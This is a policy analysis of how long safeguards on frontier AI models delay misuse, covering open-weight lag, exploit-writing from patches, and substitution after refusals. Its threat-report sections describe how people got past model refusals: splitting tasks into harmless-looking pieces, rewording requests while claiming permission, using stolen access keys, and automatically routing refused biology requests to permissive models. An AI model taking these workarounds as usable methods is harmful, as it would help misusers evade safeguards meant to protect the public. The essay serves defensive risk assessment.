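Closed models may exist for months before the public can use them, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A model that only its developer can use adds little misuse risk unless someone steals it, so estimates of how much harm safeguards have delayed should start from the public release. But defenders who get early access have a longer head start than the public dates suggest.

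All these estimates compare open models with closed ones. But a misuser need not wait for open-weight models to catch up if a closed model near the frontier has weak safeguards, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did before Google added its filter. Frontier-only protection can therefore be expected to last at most as long as the open-weight lag, and that long only if every closed developer near the frontier has strong safeguards.

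Frontier abilities reach the largest open-weight models first and home computers later. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could in principle monitor its customers, but nobody can monitor a model on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An ability might therefore reach well-equipped criminals after four to seven months and anyone with a gaming computer a few months later.

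### What a delay is worth

This example again uses an added epidemic risk of 0.95 percentage points a year from AI that can teach novices to make influenza virus. If strong safeguards keep that ability from misusers for L months, they avoid 0.95 × L/12 percentage points of risk. The second column of the table shows the result if the safeguards work perfectly and weaker models don't help misusers. The third assumes that half of misusers get past the safeguards. The last assumes instead that everyone who is refused can switch to an open model that already adds two fifths of the risk, which is close to the rough estimate from the forecasts about novices in the laboratory.

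| Lag | Perfect safeguards | Half get past them | Weaker models already add two fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.24 points | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 4 months | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 7 months | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 10 months | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

These gains are one-off, because the full yearly risk returns when the lag ends, but they are still large for a disaster of this size. On Righetti's estimate of about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a four-month delay would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths. But the four-month figure comes from tests of general and cyber ability, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for how much models help people in a laboratory.

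Better defences can add to the gain. If a four-month head start lets defenders remove a fifth of the danger a year earlier than they otherwise would have, it avoids another 0.19 points, for a total of 0.51. But if defences would have improved just as fast without the head start, the delay is worth slightly less than the table shows, because the danger would already have been falling during those months.

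### Why the benefit recurs

Closed models keep gaining new abilities, and open models take time to match each one. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. As long as this lag lasts, safeguards on frontier models delay each new danger, though they don't prevent any of them permanently.

But the recurring benefit shrinks as a share of total risk if old dangers remain. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears at the start of each year and adds 0.3 points of yearly risk. Suppose also that frontier safeguards work perfectly and open models catch up after four months.

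| Year | Risk with no safeguards | Risk with frontier-only coverage | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |

The safeguards avoid 0.1 points of risk every year, but by the third year most of the risk comes from abilities that open models already have. If defenders could eliminate each danger within a year of when it first appears, the safeguards would keep avoiding 33% of the risk. So frontier-only coverage can work as a long-term policy only if defences outside the models remove old dangers about as fast as AI creates new ones.

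### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can usually do it more cheaply, and trying to stop them permanently would require very intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to harm. AISI makes the same argument about cybersecurity and calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

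Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the clearest trial of this idea. It gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a similarly capable open-weight model arrived. That model, GLM-5.3, came out in August after Z.ai had held back its weights for two weeks, so the defenders' head start lasted a little under five months.

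Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of their models. The essay *a year to fix security* acknowledges this motive but agrees with Anthropic's warning. It says the industry can now find and fix flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes onto people's machines.

Early results from Glasswing suggest that writing the fixes was hard too. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, summarises what happened when Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects:

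| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Fewer than one in twenty of the confirmed serious flaws had a patch. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how serious the flaws were.

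These figures cover only the first six and a half weeks, and some maintainers had probably just heard about their bugs. At the same average rate, maintainers would have needed more than ten months to fix the 530 reported flaws and about two and a half years to fix all 1,587. They may well have sped up since, but they would have had to work several times faster to finish before GLM-5.3 arrived.

Mozilla did much better. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and Firefox downloads its own updates. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and the companies that use their software have to install each fix themselves.

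A five-month buffer was therefore long enough for some defenders to fix years of accumulated bugs. It is less useful for flaws found afterwards.

### From patches to working attacks

When a company publishes a security fix, the change to the code can reveal the flaw it corrects. Until users install the update, an attacker who works out the flaw can still use it against them. This period is called the patch gap. Specialists used to need weeks to turn a fix into an attack, which gave most users time to update.

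*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) found that Mythos Preview could turn software patches into working exploits in hours. It produced exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. The first took under an hour, and the corrected version of Firefox came out 18 days after that patch became public. None of Anthropic's publicly available models produced more than two, even with their safeguards off. Mythos Preview also produced eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000, while the public models produced none.

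At that point, restricting access to Mythos Preview kept an important ability from attackers. Less than five months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could do similar work. It compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

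GLM-5.3 did more than Mythos Preview in one respect, because its attacks in the October study had to work against the whole Firefox browser, while Anthropic tested Mythos Preview only against the part that runs JavaScript. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preparation and early trials, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay far more than $1,000 for a first success.

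GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, even though the researchers spent around another $100,000 trying. In July, Kimi K3 had also failed to produce a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. As of October, the buffer had not yet ended for the best-defended software. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They wrote before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

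The Firefox result weakens the case for the adaptation buffer because Mozilla had used its time well. Early access helped it clear a backlog of old bugs, but every new fix opens another patch gap by revealing clues about the bug before users have the update, and a company may fix hundreds of bugs in a month. A further head start would not solve this. Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster.

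### Defenders who need longer than a few months

The main objection to relying on a buffer is that many defenders cannot adapt in four to seven months, however much warning they get. Factories, hospitals and makers of connected household devices are among the slowest. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on a manufacturer for updates. The median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital, while attackers on average start exploiting a flaw within a day of its disclosure.

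*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 that became known as "Black October" and left emergency response teams overstretched. Lambert, who had previously been less worried about open models, saw it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The wave may be partly a good sign, since defenders know about a flaw once it is disclosed, but it also means more patches for organisations that were already behind.

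Restricting the best models can still give defenders useful time, although some commentators conclude that it is no longer worthwhile. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer believe powerful hacking abilities can be limited to well-meaning users. The agencies are probably right about the long run. But when Uren wrote, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, and defenders had about two more months before one did, which is enough time for a company like Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs.

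Aspen Digital complains that US policy has put more effort into restricting models than into helping defenders use them. The delay gained by restricting a model does little for a water company that has no access to the model, or that gets a list of 500 possible flaws and has nobody to check them. Aspen Digital wants the government to provide training and help with checking results along with the tools. This would help defenders make better use of the delay, but wouldn't lengthen it.

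In biology, the buffer may be too short to put the most important defence, compulsory screening of DNA orders, in place. Compulsory screening needs legislation, which is slow. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. A screening law with the same delay would take effect well after a seven-month lag had ended, unless lawmakers passed it before any model had the dangerous ability.

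## What misusers do when the best model refuses

Substitution occurs when a would-be misuser switches from a protected model to an unprotected one. Safeguarding only the most capable models is more effective when substitution is less common. Some determined users have switched models after a refusal, but many first looked for another way to use the same model. Nobody has measured how many people give up.

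### What holds people back

Someone who gets a refusal may not know that less protected models exist, or which of them are any good. Running one privately can also be hard. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But by the day after Z.ai released the weights, nine companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, so people could use it without owning the hardware. Most of these companies charged less than a third of the price of Claude Opus.

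After a refusal, some misusers may not switch to a weaker model because its answers may be too poor to be worth the trouble, or because they have built scripts and routines around one company's product. Fear of being traced may lead a nervous person to stop, assuming that the company has reported them. It may lead a more careful person to move to a downloaded model, which leaves no records with anyone.

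How much these barriers matter depends on who is asking. A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up after one refusal. A criminal who makes a living from fraud or extortion can spend a weekend testing alternatives. A state agency can buy its own servers and hire people to run them, so the quality of the alternative models is the only barrier likely to hold it back for long.

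In the simple model, s (the share of refused misusers who switch) is therefore probably lower for harms that casual users cause than for harms that depend on a few skilled groups.

### Ways round a refusal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed record of what people do after a model refuses. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some of the ways people got around Anthropic's refusals, bans and other controls.

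| What they did | Who did it | Which model they then used |
|---|---|---|
| Split the work into harmless-looking pieces | An Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude had mostly refused | Claude |
| Stole access keys from paying customers | A French-speaking hacktivist attacking political parties | Claude |
| Moved to an older or smaller model | A researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 |
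| Moved to less protected closed models | Z.ai staff trying to copy cyber skills from Claude Fable | Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model |
| Sent refused requests elsewhere automatically | A platform used by virologists | A competitor's model |

Someone who splits up a task or steals a key is still using the protected model, so these are failures of its safeguards, not cases of substitution. They also suggest that people try the easiest workaround first and move to a worse model only when the better one becomes too much trouble. If so, substitution will become more common as frontier safeguards improve.

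The virologists' platform is the clearest case of substituting another model for one that refuses. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform had dozens of life scientists as customers, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer had set it up to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

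Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days. The developer then changed the service to route biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Because one developer had done this work, none of the scientists had to know which models were permissive or learn to use a new one. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

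In the bird flu case, the safeguards came closer to working as Anthropic intended. Its filters kept the researcher off its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The researcher could have used a better unprotected model than Haiku 4.5. By May 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores more than eight points higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Perhaps the researcher didn't know about Kimi, or preferred a familiar product, or was also using Kimi without Anthropic's knowledge. This case suggests that, contrary to the simple model, some people who switch don't find the most useful alternative.

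The Z.ai case shows that a substitute doesn't have to have open weights. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff gave up on Fable because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and chose the other two models specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Both were closed models that their developers could have protected better.

### Why many misusers stay with closed models

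Many criminals and government hackers kept using closed models when capable open ones were available. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected using Claude for espionage in September 2025. DeepSeek had released the weights of R1 eight months earlier, so the group could have run a strong Chinese model on its own machines.

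The same pattern appeared in Russian espionage in 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking unit, used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used an American company's service, so that company could see its tools and plans.

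Better quality is one likely reason misusers take this risk. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets went back to Claude within hours of a failed test firing to work out what had gone wrong. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Claude's name is valuable enough that one gang sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on something else.

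However, a simpler explanation for much of this is that closed models often helped. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill, and he edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, said that he had permission to test the systems, and got what he wanted.

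The closed models objected only ten times in the attacker's 1,000 sessions, so he had no reason to look for another. His continued use of them doesn't show what he would have done if they had refused him consistently. Uren thinks the attacker could have automated the attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally. Most cases in the threat reports leave the same question open, because they describe people whom the safeguards had failed to stop.

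There is less evidence about well-protected models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it reported in September. Misusers may have given up on Fable or gone elsewhere. But Fable was on sale for only a little over two months of the period the report covered, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### Who has moved to open-weight models

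Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios. Some users only had to claim they were protecting their own company from attack, and others got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that criminals had been buying malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys from each other. With GLM-5.2 they could build such tools themselves.

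Forum posts show interest, but not how many people switched or whether switching helped them. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware that researchers had found was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. An unprotected model does not give them that skill.

A case in Mali provides firmer evidence of a local model in use. A consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the platform kept working.

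Other users combined models from the start. A Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software for suppressing air defences. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human staff, and an image model to make profile pictures. These personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Research has found that a misuser can do more with protected and unprotected models together than with either alone.

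Threat reports are bound to miss most misuse that involves only locally run models, because a developer of closed models can see only its own users. Anthropic learned about the local models in Mali because the consultant was also a Claude customer. The reports therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models, by an amount that can't be determined from the reports.

The cases are also poor evidence about casual misusers, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. Attackers' computers would be a better source. The security firm OALABS Research knew which models the hacker in Addis Ababa had used because it received a copy of his working files. If investigators recorded the models on every seized machine, researchers could start to estimate how common misuse of locally run models is.

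### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

For almost three weeks in June 2026, the US government made the most capable public model unavailable but left nearly all others available. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted security partners. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. Reuters saw the letter, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

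Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and released the weights three days later. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

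The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model Anthropic then tried could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the suspension did not deny attackers anything in the Amazon report, though it did deny them Fable 5's other capabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

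*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an essay on a personal website, used OpenRouter's traffic data to work out where Anthropic's customers went. It measured traffic as shares of all tokens that users sent to models through the service.

| Week in June | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM-5.2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
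| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The essay concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but Anthropic's share had peaked in the week it launched Fable 5. At the end of June, its share was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch, and its traffic was about a fifth higher because the whole market had grown. People who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8, and many probably did.

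GLM's gain was also a little smaller than it looks, because the weekly shares seem to leave out the older GLM-5.1. The essay's daily figures show that GLM-5.1 already handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. With both versions included, Z.ai's models rose from about 2% of traffic to about 7%.

The daily figures also suggest that the new release mattered more than the suspension. On the three days after the order, GLM-5.1's traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. It jumped to over 230 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced the open release of GLM-5.2. Two of those three days fell on a weekend, and some developers may have been waiting to see how long the order would last. Still, a cheap, widely discussed new model would have attracted users in any month. Quartz (2026) reports that companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since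 early February, well before the order.

In the same weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This makes the cause harder to isolate. Some customers may have moved because they no longer trusted the supply of American models in general.

The June data can't give a value for s, mainly because OpenRouter counts all users, and most of them are presumably doing ordinary work. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, and its filters already blocked most dangerous cyber requests, so a criminal lost much less than a programmer did.

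People who already work with AI can adopt a new model quickly. GLM-5.2 handled about 255 billion tokens on OpenRouter the day after its announcement. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". A misuser can also split requests between models, sending a less protected model only those that Claude refuses, as the developer of the virologists' platform did.

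Such a user also becomes harder to notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* includes a warning that a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". When Anthropic's filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the company now tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that it also controls. This may reduce the risk, and it keeps ordinary users from leaving over a false alarm, but it will not satisfy someone whose request Opus 4.8 also refuses.

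### Displacement of other crimes

Criminologists call this kind of substitution displacement and have studied it for decades. A burglar who finds new locks on one street may try the next street, come back at another time or take up shoplifting. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that made particular crimes harder, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved.

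Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of these observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the scheme's target, in 27%. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those studies, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the scheme achieved.

A crime prevention scheme may also reduce crime outside the area it covers, because offenders don't know where it ends. Something similar could happen with AI if someone refused by one chatbot assumes that they all refuse, or that someone is now watching. The review is a good reason to doubt that every casual misuser switches to another model.

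The comparison with street crime is much weaker for determined misusers. Trying another street takes time and risks arrest, while trying another model may take a minute. Evaluators of crime prevention also look for displaced crime mainly in the surrounding area, but an AI user can switch to a model hosted anywhere in the world, where nobody is counting misuse. The evaluators' percentages give every observation equal weight, although for a harm like bioweapons the few people who switch may account for most of the danger.

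Cybercrime is a closer match, because its tools are also software. Police in several countries have been shutting down the services that criminals use to spread malware and steal passwords. Uren cites research by the security company Proofpoint showing that one of these services, Rhadamanthys, gained customers as police closed its rivals. Police closed Rhadamanthys too in November 2025, and its customers had to look for alternatives. Other services returned after three to six months.

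These criminals mostly switched, but each move took time because they had to rebuild their attacks around a different tool. Switching AI models may take less time, since many programs let the user choose a model in the settings. Police can also disrupt a criminal service again when it returns, as they have done, but they can't recall a model from people who have downloaded it.

### Chemicals left outside the rules

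American controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine had a gap much like the one in frontier-only coverage, and producers moved to the products that the rules left out. A 1988 federal law regulated bulk sales of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that illegal laboratories turn into the drug, but exempted over-the-counter medicines, so producers began to use ephedrine tablets. Congress ended the exemption for tablets containing only ephedrine in 1993, and producers turned to pseudoephedrine tablets, which Congress brought under control in 1996.

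In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the United States. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared the drug's price and purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown.

The price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by about half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. But as producers found other sources, the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. The study found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

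The temporary fall in hospital admissions was still a benefit, as a few months without a dangerous AI ability would be. The comparison understates the value of AI safeguards in one respect. The same drug could be made from tablets as from bulk powder, but a weaker model may be unable to give a misuser the help they need, even if it answers freely.

In one respect, comparing AI safeguards to controls on methamphetamine ingredients makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. A methamphetamine producer uses up the chemicals with every batch and has to keep buying more, so a new control can interrupt production even years after the trade began. Someone who has downloaded a model can use the same copy indefinitely, so a later rule will not cause even a temporary shortage.

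## How much one more unprotected model adds

Someone who already has a good unprotected model gains little from another that is about as good. Developers use this argument to justify releasing open-weight models, and some companies' policies also let them use it when deciding how well to protect closed ones. The argument is often right about a single release. But many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, and a company's safeguards can still prevent harm when a rival has none.

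### Marginal, absolute and cumulative risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one more model's release adds to the risk from models and tools already available. If R is the yearly risk of some harm before the release and R′ is the yearly risk after it, the marginal risk is R′ − R and the absolute risk is R′. The cumulative risk is the rise in yearly risk since some fixed date, which equals the sum of the marginal risks of every release since then.

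Suppose people who misuse AI always choose the best unprotected model, and the best one now adds 0.76 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. A new model that would add 0.80 points on its own has a marginal risk of only 0.04 points, and one that would add 0.70 has a marginal risk of zero. But either new model would more than triple the 0.3% yearly baseline risk in the 2025 expert survey if it were the only unprotected model.

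Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it was without open models and how well existing defences handled it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *International AI Safety Report* later adopted the same comparison for open-weight models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

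The marginal risk of one more unprotected model depends heavily on how the analyst counts closed models that have safeguards. Suppose the best closed model would add 0.95 points of risk without safeguards, half of misusers get past its safeguards, and the other half switch to an open-weight model that adds 0.40. The total added risk is 0.675 points. If a developer then releases an open-weight model that would add 0.76, the total rises to 0.855, so the marginal risk is 0.18 points. It would be 0.36 if the closed model's safeguards worked perfectly, and zero if it had none, because everyone would already be using the closed model. A capable open-weight release therefore adds more risk when frontier models have better safeguards.

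### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could make the model, and whether the result would be more capable than models people could already use. They produced one worst-case version for biology and another for cyberattack, then compared both with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

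The table shows how the worst-case version did in biology.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly above all three |
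| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, the only one tested |

The worst-case version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but didn't substantially advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

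A highly capable model can still add little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on OpenAI's test of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, the best open and closed models scored within five points of the estimated score for human experts. It puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's best closed model on this test, rather than one point ahead. Either gap hardly matters, because some of OpenAI's biology and cyber results have margins of error of several points.

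The researchers did not produce worst-case versions of the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage. Correcting this flaw would strengthen the study's conclusion.

The comparison with o3, by contrast, understates the risk that an open-weight model of similar ability would add. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. Anyone whom o3's real safeguards stopped had less help available than this. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and adapt. OpenAI was judging its own product, although it asked SecureBio for outside tests, and those gave the less flattering comparison with o3.

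OpenAI's approach avoids a common weakness of comparisons made at release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can fine-tune a model after release and weaken its protection further, as DeepSeek's R1 illustrates. OpenAI tried to anticipate this by testing a worst-case version, but it could not account for better methods that attackers might develop later.

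The baseline has risen a lot since then. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights eight months later, scores almost 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, but with a gap that large, gpt-oss-120b is unlikely to still stand out in biology. The marginal risk of releasing an identical copy under another name today would be close to zero.

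The rising baseline also makes more dangerous releases look harmless. An open-weight model that scored 151 in August 2025 would have matched GPT-5, then the best public model, and been far ahead of gpt-oss-120b. The same model today would be slightly behind Kimi K2.6, but it could help someone misusing it just as much as in 2025, unless defences have improved.

### Ten small steps

If developers compare each release only with the last, risk can rise a long way without anyone deciding that the whole rise is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level "without any clear step change improvements", so they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

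Suppose the yearly risk of a large epidemic starts at 0.3%, and ten developers each release an open-weight model slightly more useful to attackers than the one before.

| After release | Yearly risk | Marginal risk | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | | |
| First | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Fifth | 0.8% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Tenth | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

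A rule that blocked any release adding more than 0.2 points would allow all ten, but it would block a single model that added the same total risk. Later increases also look smaller if developers report them as percentages of the existing risk, because the first release raises it by a third and the tenth by only a twelfth.

Even one of these steps is large by the standards of most safety decisions. Using Righetti's estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill, 0.1 points amounts to roughly 1,300 expected deaths a year.

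The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. These thresholds rise as closed models improve, so an equally dangerous model released a year later might get only the lighter measures.

Developers reasonably reply that refusing to release one model does little if misusers can download others that are just as good. A company that withholds its model gives up the benefits of open release, and the public may be no safer.

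Both arguments can be true. Suppose the ten releases come two months apart and the fifth developer decides not to publish. The risk stays at 0.7% for another two months, until the sixth developer's better model raises it to 0.9%. Holding back avoids 0.1 points of yearly risk for a sixth of a year, or about 0.017 points, and nothing after that. If all ten developers had held back for good, they would have avoided 1.0 points in every later year. Ten separate decisions, each worth 0.017 points, would add up to only 0.17, so most of the benefit comes from developers acting together, as with any weakest-link problem.

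Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a developer who can't influence anyone else's release. A government that can bind all ten should look at the cumulative risk, and so should developers who can agree on a common limit.

In practice, developers influence each other. A new open-weight model raises the baseline that the next developer will cite, and other developers can build on it. A comparison made on release day therefore misses part of the model's effect, because it leaves out any later models whose release it makes easier or harder to refuse.

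A fixed baseline would show the accumulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns models that could replace scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic suggests imagining, as the baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed date like this, the tenth release in the table would show a rise of 1.0 points instead of 0.1. Developers would need to publish both figures, because a fixed baseline doesn't show how much a developer's own restraint would achieve.

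### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

Companies also use marginal risk to decide how well to protect closed models. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is safe to release. If another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires against that type of harm. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation was real and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

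That text dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced it in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* with a shorter version of the clause, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the company was still using the existing framework to assess its new model, Astra.

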